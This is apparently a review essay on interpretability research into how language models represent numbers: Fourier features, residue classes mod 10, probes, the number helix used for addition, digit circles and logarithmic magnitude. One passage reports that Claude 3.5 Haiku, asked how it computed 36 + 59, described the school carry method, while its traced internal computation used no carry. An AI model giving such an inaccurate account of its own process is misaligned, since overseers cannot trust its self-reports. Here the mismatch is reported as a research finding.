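Harmonics are not a concern in networks that read notes as symbols. Silberschein, Wei and Rott Shaham (2026), in *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable*, tested one such network, Aria, on Bach chorales. They lowered one note just before a cadence, the close of a phrase, and copied the resulting activation into Aria's run on the unaltered version, one layer at a time. The swap made little difference in layers 0 to 5. From about layer 6, it increasingly led Aria to continue with a pitch class from the altered version's chord. The experiment concerned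 harmony and swapped whole activations, so it doesn't separate pitch class from height. But Aria receives A3 and A4 as different symbols with no sound attached, so any similarity between them inside the network would have to come from how composers use the notes.

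## Testing whether number features mark residue classes

Many language models receive numbers much as Aria receives notes, as symbols with no visible connection between them. In Llama 3, for example, 47 and 57 are separate tokens in a vocabulary of about 128,000, and nothing in the input shows that both end in 7. If the network groups them, it must have learned to from text.

Fu and colleagues looked for such groups in token embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that a network looks up for a token before its first layer, so it is the same wherever the token appears. Llama 3 represents each whole number from 0 to 999 as a single token, which gives 1,000 embeddings to compare.

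### From embeddings to a spectrum

The search for periods starts with a discrete Fourier transform along the number axis:

F_k = (1/√1000) Σ e(n) exp(−2πikn/1000),  n = 0, 1, …, 999

Here e(n) is the embedding of n, and k is the number of cycles a wave completes over the 1,000 numbers. The terms add up if the embeddings rise and fall in step with the wave, and mostly cancel otherwise. A period of 10 corresponds to k = 100, a period of 5 to k = 200 and a period of 2 to k = 500. The power at k is the squared length of F_k, and a peak is a power well above those at neighbouring frequencies.

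A single feature can produce peaks at all three periods. For example, a pattern that marks only the multiples of 10 repeats every ten numbers but isn't a sine wave, so it has power at k = 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500. Fu and colleagues therefore measure the total strength of the period of 10 by adding up the power at every nonzero multiple of 100.

They then train a linear probe to predict the remainder on division by a period T. The probe gives each of the T classes a score and picks the highest. They fit it on nine tenths of the numbers, test it on the rest, and rotate until every number has served as a test. Each number has only one embedding, so the probe has never seen the test numbers before. To compare periods fairly, they correct the accuracy for chance with Cohen's kappa:

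κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

They report κ as a percentage, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. An accuracy of 90% gives a κ of 89 for the last digit but 80 for odd or even.

### Peaks without classes

Fu and colleagues found the peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in language models with the usual Transformer design, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3. They also found them in Mamba and other alternatives to the Transformer, and in GloVe and FastText, older methods that learn word vectors without a large network.

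To test whether networks with these peaks also have readable residue classes, the researchers trained several networks on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. For the last digit, κ was 85 for a Transformer and 78 for Gated DeltaNet, a recent design that reads text in order and keeps a running summary. An LSTM, an older design that also keeps one, scored at chance even though it had more power at a period of 10 than the Transformer. The raw counts of how often each number occurs have the same peaks and also scored at chance.

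The earlier example of an activation Ar + Bq, where r is the last digit and q is the number of tens, shows how this can happen, and Fu and colleagues use it in their proof. Over the numbers 0–999, q averages 49.5 in every class, so the average activation for class r is Ar + 49.5B. Neighbouring class averages therefore differ by A, and the variance between class averages is A²(10² − 1)/12. The total power at a period of 10 is 1,000 times this variance, so it doesn't depend on B. But the values within each class span a range of 99B.

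Fu and colleagues illustrate this with A = 5 and two values of B, 0.03 and 31. A value of 1 lies between them.

| | B = 0.03 | B = 1 | B = 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation for 7 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Activation for 47 | 35.12 | 39 | 159 |
| Activation for 997 | 37.97 | 134 | 3,104 |
| Activation for 8 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Distance between neighbouring class averages | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Spread of each class | 2.97 | 99 | 3,069 |
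| Power at k = 100 relative to its neighbours | About 2.8 million | About 2,500 | About 2.6 |
| Best accuracy of a linear probe | 100% | 14.5% | About 11% |

*The activation Ar + Bq for the numbers 0–999, with A = 5.*

With B = 0.03, each class occupies its own stretch of the line, so the probe makes no mistakes. With B = 31, the classes are interleaved along the line. A linear probe with ten classes can divide a line into at most ten stretches, because each class's score is a linear function of position, and which of ten linear functions is highest can change at most nine times. Any long stretch contains about equally many numbers from each class, so the probe mislabels about nine tenths of them whichever label it assigns.

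The B = 1 case is the most worrying for anyone who relies on spectra, because the best possible linear probe identifies only 14.5% of last digits correctly even though the spectral peak is about 2,500 times as high as its surroundings.

A real embedding has many dimensions (1,024 in these networks), so a probe can look for a direction in which the classes lie far apart and each class is narrow. In the best direction, the ratio of between-class to within-class variance was about a hundred times smaller for the LSTM than for the Transformer. Fu and colleagues point to the LSTM's uneven within-class spread, whose variance is 8,569 times as large in the widest direction as in the narrowest. But unevenness alone doesn't make a probe fail. Under their bounds, the same power is compatible with best ratios that differ by a factor of up to about 77,000, depending on whether the classes differ along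 wide or narrow directions, and in the LSTM they evidently differ along wide ones.

### Where the peaks and the classes come from

Fu and colleagues next kept the Transformer the same but changed its training text. In some versions, they divided the text into segments with at most one, two or eight numbers each and prevented the network from looking across the boundaries. In others, they cut the text into short windows. They also replaced the numbers in each document with a run of numbers taken in order from other documents, which preserved the usual order among numbers but broke their connection with the words. In another version, they replaced every number with a random draw that preserved only how common each number is.

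| Training text | What the network can no longer learn from | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | – | 85.4 |
| Up to eight numbers per segment | Some links between numbers | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | Distant context | 72.0 |
| Up to two numbers per segment | Most links between numbers | 53.0 |
| Windows of eight tokens | All but close context | 51.7 |
| Windows of four tokens | All but very close context | 47.4 |
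| One number per segment | All links between numbers | 45.0 |
| Windows of two tokens | All but the preceding token | 40.6 |
| Swapped numbers | Links between numbers and words | 28.8 |
| Randomly drawn numbers | Everything but frequency | About 0 |

*Effects of changes to the training text in Fu and colleagues' experiments.*

The peaks survived every change, even the random draws, so the unequal frequencies of numbers in text are enough to produce them. This is probably because people write round numbers so often. A network that only records how common each number is will treat 50 differently from 51, and this difference repeats every ten numbers, but it will probably treat 53 and 57 much the same.

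The classes depend on the words and other numbers around each number. Prices often end in 9, for instance, and rough estimates in 0, so a network could learn something about last digits from words alone. When each segment contains only one number, the network has only words to learn from, and κ reaches 45. When numbers are swapped, it has only the order of numbers, and κ reaches 29. Both sources contribute, but neither alone comes close to the result for unchanged text.

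On unchanged text, κ for the other periods was 96.1 for 2, 63.5 for 5, 34.9 for 4, and near zero for 3, 7 and 9. The score for 5 is oddly low, because a number's last digit determines its remainder on division by 5. The probe got 87% of last digits right but only 71% of those remainders. This may be because a probe for a period of 5 has to give 3 and 8 the same label. They are opposite each other on a circle of period 10, so no linear probe can group them without including numbers in between. The network may therefore mark the ten last digits more clearly than the five pairs that share a remainder.

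The researchers also trained two of these Transformers further on addition. The one first trained on unchanged text learned faster than the one first trained on randomly drawn numbers. This fits the idea that residue classes are useful, but the random draws also removed everything else a model can learn about numbers from text, including which ones are large.

### Architecture and optimizer

With the text held constant, the network's design made more difference than the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training.

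| Network | κ with Muon | κ with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | – | About 0 |

*Scores for the last digit with two optimizers, from Fu and colleagues.*

Muon, the newer optimizer, helped two of the designs and slightly hurt the third. The spectra were almost identical throughout, so nobody could have predicted these differences from their peaks.

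The LSTM did no better with four layers than with twelve, but it improved when the researchers added residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. κ rose to 85 for odd or even and to 39 for the last digit, and the unevenness of the within-class spread fell from 8,569 to 1,048. Carrying forward a summary of earlier text therefore doesn't prevent an LSTM from learning the classes. Word2vec, a simple method that learns word vectors from neighbouring words, reached 29 for the last digit on the same text, well above the plain LSTM.

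### Learning classes from addition

Text isn't the only possible teacher. Fu and colleagues also trained Transformers from scratch on nothing but addition problems. In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits and the network handled them in chunks of three. To add 123,456 and 700,789, it has to produce 824 and then 245. The last chunk comes from 456 + 789 = 1,245, which wraps round at 1,000 to give 245. Every chunk of the answer follows the same rule:

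c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

Because 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000, wrapping round at 1,000 doesn't change a number's remainder when divided by any of them. The embeddings developed nearly perfect classes for all three periods with both optimizers.

In the other version, all numbers and sums were below 1,000, so each was a single token and no sum wrapped around at 1,000. Here κ stayed near chance, and the peaks varied from run to run. With AdamW, one of two runs suddenly began to solve new problems, while the other never did. A network can therefore learn to add without marking last digits in its embeddings. A further test ruled out number length as the cause. On six-digit addition, splitting numbers into three-digit chunks produced the classes, but giving each whole number a single token did not.

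The periods also depended on the base. Training on base 15 produced residue classes modulo 3, 5 and 15, while training on base 16 produced none. Fu and colleagues attribute this to factorisation, since remainders on division by 15 split into independent remainders for 3 and 5, but remainders on division by 16 have no such split. This explanation seems incomplete, because in any base, whether a sum is odd or even depends only on whether each of the two numbers is odd or even. The network trained on base 16 could have used that smaller problem but apparently didn't.

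These experiments changed the tokens in the question and the answer together. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, varied them separately by training small Transformers on three-digit addition with every combination of whole-number and single-digit tokens. How fast and how reliably the networks learned depended mainly on the answer tokens, as did which digits a linear probe could read just before the answer began. If the network had to give the whole sum at once, all three digits became readable by the last layer. If it gave one digit at a time, starting with the units, only the units digit was clearly readable.

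Fu and colleagues examined embeddings, while Baeumel and colleagues examined later activations and could at least partly read the last digit of the sum from them, even with single-token numbers. A network whose embeddings don't mark residue classes may therefore still compute the last digit.

### Probes made of sine waves

A probe for one period can't tell whether several periods together identify a number. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built a probe from sine and cosine waves to recover the exact value from 0 to 999. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, then developed a version that adjusts the waves themselves. It gives every candidate value v a score:

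s(v) = Σ z_j a_j sin(φ_j + f_j v)

The probe computes each coordinate z_j from the activation with a linear map. It also learns the strength a_j, starting point φ_j and frequency f_j of each wave, and it predicts the value with the highest score. Because the waves extend to every value, the probe can recognise numbers missing from its training, whereas an ordinary classifier with a separate label for each number would have no weights for them.

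The earlier probe was nearly perfect on held-out numbers for almost every model that Kadlčík and colleagues tested. It scored zero when they shuffled the embeddings among the numbers or replaced them with random vectors, so its accuracy didn't come from the probe's flexibility. It also beat a similar probe based on binary digits instead of waves.

Štefánik and colleagues extended the probing from embeddings to activations on recipes, medical codes, legal dates and mathematics problems. Both wave-based probes recovered unseen numbers with over 80% accuracy in nearly all cases, though accuracy was lower in the first and last layers. Probes trained on real sentences also worked on artificial sums, but probes trained on artificial sums did poorly on real sentences.

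The title's claim that the representations are universal is too strong. Kadlčík and colleagues had already reported that OLMo 2 32B shows little of the wave pattern and makes errors in only 0.05% of additions. The later paper leaves out models with more than 30 billion parameters, including this one, for lack of hardware. It also reports that all its models agree perfectly on their 63 strongest frequencies, but the researchers chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement. The comparison with ordinary word tokens, which agreed much less, is better evidence.

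A wave-based probe that recovers 47 exactly also recovers its last digit, but this doesn't show that the network has a separate feature for numbers ending in 7. The probe can combine all the waves, including long ones that indicate the number's approximate size. Fu and colleagues' probe tests residue classes more directly, though the wave-based probes test more strictly whether several periodic features fit together.

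### Shared digits, tokens and contexts

A network might represent numbers with the same last digit similarly because they share a character or a token, or appear in similar contexts, rather than because they belong to the same residue class. Notes an octave apart might likewise sound alike for reasons other than their pitch class.

Tokenization is the easiest confound to check. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen models and early versions of Llama give each digit its own token, whereas newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. With one token per digit, 47 and 57 both end in the token 7, so a probe at that position can succeed by identifying the token, even if the model has no feature for the residue class mod 10. Single-token numbers avoid this problem.

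In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) compared Llama 3 8B, which groups digits into tokens, with Mistral 7B, which reads digit by digit. They trained a circular probe for each digit on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested it on the other 200. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 and 92% in Mistral. Probes for most other bases stayed below about 20%. The similar scores suggest that models don't need shared digit tokens to represent digits this way, but the comparison only partly tests this. Llama 3 splits four-digit numbers such as 1,234 into 123 and 4, so about half of its numbers also ended in a single-digit token.

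The same problem weakens one of Fu and colleagues' additional tests, which used numbers up to 999,999. They probed a middle layer at the last token of each number, and the pretrained models scored almost perfectly for periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. But the last token always includes the last digit. For a six-digit number in Llama 3 it includes the last three, so only longer periods, such as 10,000, require information from an earlier token.

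Characters are harder to rule out, because a network can learn how a token is spelled without direct access to its characters. *What do tokens know about their characters* (2022) suggests two ways this could happen. The same text can be split into tokens differently in different places, so a network might learn from "4 7" that the token 47 ends in 7. Some characters also tend to go with certain meanings or grammatical roles. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) found that embeddings contain little spelling information beyond the first letter. In three of their four models, a probe identified the first letter with over 80% accuracy but did steadily worse at later positions. They tested only words of at least five letters, and digits may be easier to learn because there are only ten. Still, a last digit is in the second or third position, where the probe was already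 less accurate.

Fu and colleagues' segments provide another check because each contains only one number. A text that spells out 47 as separate digits contains several number tokens, so the segment boundaries would have broken the connection between those tokens. κ was still 45, which such spelling can't explain.

Models seem to use shared digits when they compare numbers. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six language models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999, a range they chose so that each number would be a single token. Numerical distance alone explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings. Edit distance, the number of characters that must change to turn one number into the other, explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. When the prompt labelled the numbers as integers,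 the share for edit distance fell to about 16%. These ratings show that spelling still has an influence when each number has its own token, but they don't isolate residue classes, because edit distance treats a shared first digit like a shared last digit.

Periods that don't divide a power of ten provide a stronger control, because shared last digits can't explain their residue classes. For example, 47 and 61 leave the same remainder on division by 7 but have no digit in common. Fu and colleagues tested eight pretrained models, and all were nearly perfect for periods of 2, 5 and 10. For a period of 7, seven were at or near chance, while DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest, reached a κ of 84. For a period of 3, three models scored about 99 or higher. In the smallest models, however, the best-marked classes were those that the last digit determines, a pattern that knowledge of spelling would also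 produce.

The other control keeps the class and changes the written form. Levy and Geva tested their probes, which had not been trained on words, on "zero" to "fifty" in Llama 3 8B and reached 68.6% accuracy in the best layer. But "twenty-seven" and "thirty-seven" share a word just as 27 and 37 share a digit. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) made a larger change. They trained a linear probe on numerals to read the remainder on division by 10 from an early layer of Pythia-1.4B, and applied it to number words, weekdays, months and letters. The probe gave the right class for 94 of 102 items, such as 2 for February.

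For items early in a sequence, this may show only that the network connects February with the number 2, and not with 12 or 32. Items beyond the tenth are better evidence, because the probe has to treat K, the eleventh letter, as a 1, for example. The letters K to Z and the words "eleven" to "twenty" make 26 such items. The probe failed on only eight items in total, so it must have classified most of these 26 correctly, although they share no digits with the numerals it had learned from.

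## Testing whether magnitude is represented and processed separately

A network that represents 47 only as a number ending in 7 can't tell it from 7 or 97. To judge sizes or complete a sum, it also needs some representation of magnitude. Addition is a useful test because a wrong answer can suggest whether the network failed on the last digit or on magnitude. For 36 + 59, which is 95, an answer of 85 has the right last digit but is off by ten, while 94 is nearly the right size but has the wrong last digit.

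### Removing long and short periods

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) were the first to separate magnitude from periodic category by intervention, in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer language model, on sums of two numbers up to 260, until it solved 99.7% of new problems. In each layer, attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the activation at a single position. Both add their output to a running total, from which the model computes a score for every possible answer. Researchers can therefore work out how much each part of a layer raises or lowers the score of each number.

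For 15 + 93, one MLP gave higher scores to all the even numbers, while most MLPs gave higher scores to numbers near 108. Nearly all the attention modules raised the scores of whole residue classes. Zhou and colleagues then broke these scores down into waves along the number axis. A long wave can raise only a broad region, since one with a period of 520 that peaks at 108 is lower at 107 and 109 by less than 0.01% of its amplitude. A wave with a period of 2 differs between neighbouring numbers by twice its amplitude, but has the same value at 108 and 208.

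The researchers filtered out either the long or the short periods, with the dividing line at about 10.4.

| Filtered part | Accuracy without long periods | Accuracy without short periods |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

*GPT-2-XL's accuracy on addition after filtering, from Zhou and colleagues. The unfiltered model reached 99.7%.*

Without long periods in its MLPs, the model missed by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short periods in its attention, it missed by less than 6 and had trouble with the last digit.

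This is close to a double dissociation, since each filter spares what the other damages. However, a double dissociation requires two tasks, and both kinds of error occurred on one. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the filtered model could tell if a sum was odd or if it was greater than 100. The errors also follow partly from the filter. Once it removes the long waves from a part's scores, the remaining waves repeat at least every 10.4 numbers and can barely separate 108 from 98.

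The filter doesn't explain the difference between attention and MLPs in the same way. Removing the long periods lowered accuracy by 64 percentage points in the MLPs and by less than one in attention. Removing the short periods lowered it by 21 points in attention and 2 in the MLPs, but removing them from both lowered it by 73, so each part apparently compensates for some of the other's loss. The experiment therefore shows a double dissociation between kinds of error but not between tasks, and only a partial division of labour between attention and MLPs.

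A model can also represent magnitude without periodic category. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from scratch, it showed no short-period features. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its errors were often off by one. GPT-2-small reached only 54% from scratch, but 100% in all five runs when it started with number embeddings from a model trained on text. Those embeddings also contain information about magnitude, so the improvement may not come entirely from short-period features.

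### The number helix

Filtering shows what different periods contribute to an answer, but not how the network represents the numbers it is adding. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a formula for this. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99, and modelled the activation for a number a as

h(a) = c₀a + Σ [c_T cos(2πa/T) + d_T sin(2πa/T)],  T = 2, 5, 10, 100

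Each c and d is a direction in the activation space. The formula describes a generalised helix, with four circles that share one line. To fit it, the researchers reduced the activations to the 100 directions of greatest variation, found the best coefficients by linear regression, and converted the result back to the full space. They chose the period of 100 partly because it was strong in the data and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

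The researchers tested the fit by putting it into the running model. Suppose the model is working on 21 + 59. They replace the activation for 21 with the helix's approximation of the activation for 36 and measure how much the score for 95, the sum of 36 and 59, rises. They compared the helix with the real activation for 36 and with three other approximations, averaging the results over 100 pairs of problems.

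| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles without the line | Nine main directions of variation | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

*Rise in the score of the right answer in GPT-J, at the best layer for each approximation, from Kantamneni and Tegmark.*

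For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the real activation, and the circles alone had 82%. The line therefore adds little, but size may still matter, because one of the circles has a period of 100, which gives every number from 0 to 99 a different position. The sine of that circle alone explains 61% of the variance in *a*. In GPT-J, the sine's direction overlaps with the line's, while most of the other directions are nearly at right angles.

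The line doesn't make the long circle redundant either. In Pythia-6.9B, when the formula included the line and only one circle, the best period was 100. A more informative comparison would remove only the long circle and keep the line and the three short circles.

The other tasks give weak evidence of separation. On division by 5 with rounding down, which depends mostly on size, a smooth polynomial did as well as the helix, although it did far worse on addition. The row for remainders is harder to interpret. A ninth-degree polynomial can change direction at most eight times, so it can't follow the alternation of odd and even numbers up to 99. Its score of 0.88 must come largely from something other than parity, perhaps from overwriting the wrong number.

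Kantamneni and Tegmark also deleted the whole helix from GPT-J's activations, which harmed addition about as much as deleting the layer's entire activation. This is good evidence that the model needs the helix. But the deletion removed class and size together, so Zhou and colleagues' filters are still the better test of whether one can be impaired without the other.

### Why a line is not enough

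In principle, a network could add numbers by moving along a line, without using circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number activations with an R² of 0.997, then added pairs of numbers by adding their positions on it. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

An R² of 0.997 is too imprecise for reliable addition. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of 28.9, so the unexplained 0.3% of the variance means a typical error of about 1.6. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, adding two such estimates raises the typical error to about 2.2, and the total falls within half a unit of the right answer only about 18% of the time.

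Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the circles protect against such errors. The sum 36 + 59 shows how, if each circle adds by adding angles:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | Meaning | Effect of a 10° error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd | 0.06 |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 | 2.8 |

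*The sum 36 + 59 on four circles. The last column gives the error in whole-number steps.*

An error of 10 degrees on the long circle puts the answer anywhere from about 92 to 98. The same error on the short circles is too small to change the last digit, and 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5. The size estimate therefore only has to be within 5 of the right answer. An estimate of 89, for example, is closer to 85 than to 95, so it would produce an answer that is ten too low.

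Most of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers to addition problems had the correct last digit but were off by ten, with 46% ten too low and 28% ten too high. Forgetting to carry the one would also make an answer ten too low, so Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether these errors were more common when the last digits added up to more than ten. They were not, which fits a poor estimate of the sum's size better than a forgotten carry. Zhou and colleagues found that all the wrong answers from two larger models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were off by multiples of 10, although errors alone can't establish how those models add.

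### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the same sum, 36 + 59. They replaced the model's MLPs with an approximation made of features that are mostly inactive and easier to interpret, then tracked which features influenced others.

The model computed 36 + 59 along two paths. In one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. In the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, these results give 95. Neither path carried a one, but when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its output described the usual school method, which does.

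The feature for 6 + 9 was also active outside arithmetic. In a list of scientific references, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. This intervention does well on both Cause and Isolate, the terms used for facts about cities, because the last digit changed as intended and the decade stayed the same.

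This is only one example, and it changes the class without testing the reverse. The approximation also had a reconstruction error of about 22%. Some of the features respond to numbers that begin with a particular digit, such as those in the nineties. Smooth waves don't describe these features, so the two paths may not correspond exactly to short and long periods.

### Digits instead of magnitude

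Features for leading digits could also mean that a network has no general representation of size and stores each digit as a separate category. Levy and Geva argue for something similar. Their circular probes read the tens and hundreds digits as well as the last, and the model's errors fit this view. When they gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by exact multiples of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of wrong answers had just one incorrect digit, often not the last. With an error of this kind, the model would answer 633 or 823 when the correct sum is 833, rather than a closer number such as 831.

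They also asked the model which of two numbers was larger when the two differed in only one digit. If it used a number line, pairs that differ in the hundreds should be the easiest, because they are furthest apart. Instead, the model was least accurate on those pairs, at 92%, compared with 97% for pairs that differed in the tens and 94% for pairs that differed in the last digit. This is the clearest evidence against a number line in such comparisons, at least for numbers written in digits.

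The probes are less decisive. A circle for the tens digit gives every number from 30 to 39 the same angle and then jumps at 40, whereas a circle with a period of 100 turns smoothly. But the smooth circle accounts for about 97% of the variance in the stepped one, so a probe trained on one will largely succeed on the other. They differ mainly near the boundaries, where 39 is closer to 40 than to 31 on the smooth circle but shares an angle with 31 on the stepped one. Kantamneni and Tegmark found some evidence for the smooth version in GPT-J. When they fitted a circle of period 100 without any numbers ending in 3, 93 fell between 89 and 95, as it would on a smooth circle.

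Levy and Geva report that reading a whole number from a single circle with a period of 2,000 worked less than 1% of the time. The circle could still encode approximate size, because neighbouring numbers on it are only 0.18 degrees apart, so even a small error in the angle would give the wrong number.

To test whether Llama 3 8B uses the digit circles, Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle while the model completed sums such as 375 + 0. Moving the tens digit should change the answer to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A comparable change along a line gave the intended number less than 1% of the time. The circles clearly affect the answer, but the many failures suggest that the model also represents the number in some other form, which Levy and Geva acknowledge is possible.

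Comparing numbers by size can also lead a model to a different answer than comparing them by digits. Marjieh and colleagues told six models that a compound was needed at 785 parts per million and offered test tubes at 685 and 791. 791 is much closer to 785, but 685 shares more digits with it. On three-digit problems like this, Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tube 37% of the time, Llama 3.1 70B 11% and GPT-4o 0.02%. On five-digit problems, the rates rose to 47%, 19% and 0.4%.

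Marjieh and colleagues attribute these errors to the model treating numbers as strings of characters, but periodic features could also produce them. The wrong option always differed from the target only in the first digit, as with 785 and 685, which are at the same position on every circle with a period of 2, 5, 10 or 100. Testing wrong options that share the target's first digits instead of its last could distinguish the two explanations.

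### Logarithmic number lines

The helix represents magnitude along a straight line, but people's rough sense of number is closer to logarithmic. The step from 10 to 20 seems larger than the step from 510 to 520. Marjieh and colleagues found the same in their models' similarity ratings. Their measure of numerical distance amounts to one minus the smaller number divided by the larger, so it is 0.5 for 10 and 20 but only about 0.02 for 510 and 520. Together, this measure and edit distance explained 73% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 57% when the researchers used the ordinary difference between the numbers instead.

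A model's activations could be organised differently from the ratings it outputs. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) looked for a number line in the activations of six models. They took the activations for numbers from 1 to 20 and from groups around 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten, projected them onto the single direction in which they varied most, and measured how the gaps between groups grew. Each gap should be ten times the one before on a linear number line, and all the gaps should be equal on a logarithmic one. The fitted growth factors ranged from 0.54 to 1.33, much closer to the logarithmic value of 1 than to the linear value of 10.

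The result depends on how the researchers chose the direction. When they used one that best predicted the numbers themselves, the factors ranged from 1.15 to 14.87. Such a direction favours a straight line, so this is not strong evidence against a logarithm. The control with random letters is a bigger problem. AlQuabeh and colleagues used letter sequences of similar lengths to the numbers. In Pythia-2.8B, these were almost as well ordered as the numbers and had nearly the same growth factor (0.53 against 0.54), so the apparent number line in that model may mostly reflect length. In Llama-3.1-8B, the main direction barely kept the numbers in order.

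*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) compared distances between whole activations, which avoids choosing a single direction. The study used 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with seven to eight billion parameters. A logarithmic scale fitted the distances better than a linear one in every layer of the main analysis. In Llama's best layers, the logarithmic scale explained 83 to 88% of the variation in distance, compared with 14 to 32% for the linear scale. Size on a logarithmic scale also mattered much more than the number of digits.

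Cacioli proposes that a network with limited capacity does best to keep small numbers further apart because they are far more common in text. Among six million whole numbers in web text, frequency fell steeply as the numbers grew, as this explanation requires. But the study didn't change the frequencies in the training text to see whether the scale changed with them.

The study also reports no sign of periodic features beyond the logarithmic pattern, but its tests were unlikely to detect any. Of the 17 test numbers from 10 upwards, 16 end in 0, so a feature for the last digit would barely vary among them. The study also skipped its planned analysis of periodic features, which was to run only if the other scales fit poorly. Cacioli's results are therefore evidence of a logarithmic representation of size across three orders of magnitude, and are compatible with the circular representations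 that others found.

They are also compatible with a roughly straight line over a shorter range. A straight line explains about 80% of the variance in the logarithms of the numbers from 1 to 99, so a plot of GPT-J's main number direction could look fairly straight even if it were somewhat compressed.

Cacioli also tested whether the models use the size direction. Llama had to choose the larger of two quantities in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Its accuracy rose from 75% when the quantities differed by 5% to 89% when one was three times the other. People show the same pattern when they compare rough amounts, but it differs from Levy and Geva's results with digits. In layer 5, moving the activation along the size direction changed Llama's choices four times as much as moving it in random directions. In layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the ratio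 was only 1.2. The contrast between layers was weaker in Mistral, with ratios of 2.9 and 2.3. Even in layer 5, the average change was under three percentage points, and nobody checked whether the last digit stayed the same.

### A separate line or the longest periods

These findings fit two accounts of magnitude. A network might represent size along a line, in addition to its circles. Or it might have only periodic features, and those with the longest periods could serve as a measure of size because they don't repeat within the relevant range.

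Evidence from addition mostly favours the periodic account. The circles did almost as well as the full helix, and a logarithmic line would not help with addition, because summing the logarithms of 36 and 59 gives the logarithm of their product, 2,124. Feucht and colleagues found that an intermediate sum of 14 raised the probabilities of both 14 and 114, which also looks like the effect of a circle with a long period.

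The wave-based probes of Štefánik and colleagues recover exact values without a separate term for size, but their success can't rule out a magnitude line. The waves encode the probe's candidate values, while the coordinates it reads from the activation can come from any direction, including a magnitude line. Over a limited range, very slow waves are nearly straight, so they can turn a position on that line into a score for each candidate. The format stays much the same through most of the network, since a probe trained on all but one of a model's middle layers also read the remaining layer almost perfectly.

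Other results require a component that doesn't repeat every 100. In GPT-J, the distance between two numbers' activations keeps growing, though ever more slowly, as their difference increases to 99. If all the model's periods divided 100, then 0 and 99 would be as close as 0 and 1. The logarithmic distances from 1 to 1,000 also suggest a component that doesn't repeat every 100. A line would explain both findings, but so would waves with periods well above the largest number tested.

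The evidence that networks process size and class separately is stronger than the evidence that they represent size along a separate line. Whichever account is right, a network can lose either size or class and largely keep the other. Comparisons of rough amounts may well rely on a different, more compressed measure of size, and a network could have both measures.

An intervention near 100 could distinguish a network that represents size on a line from one that represents it on a circle with a period of 100. A researcher could start from 95 and increase only the size component by ten, leaving the last digit unchanged. The line would give 105, and the circle would give 5. GPT-J would be a poor choice for this test because its main number direction jumps at 100, and its two-digit and three-digit numbers may not share a line.

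## Testing whether a weekday or month circle is a continuous dimension

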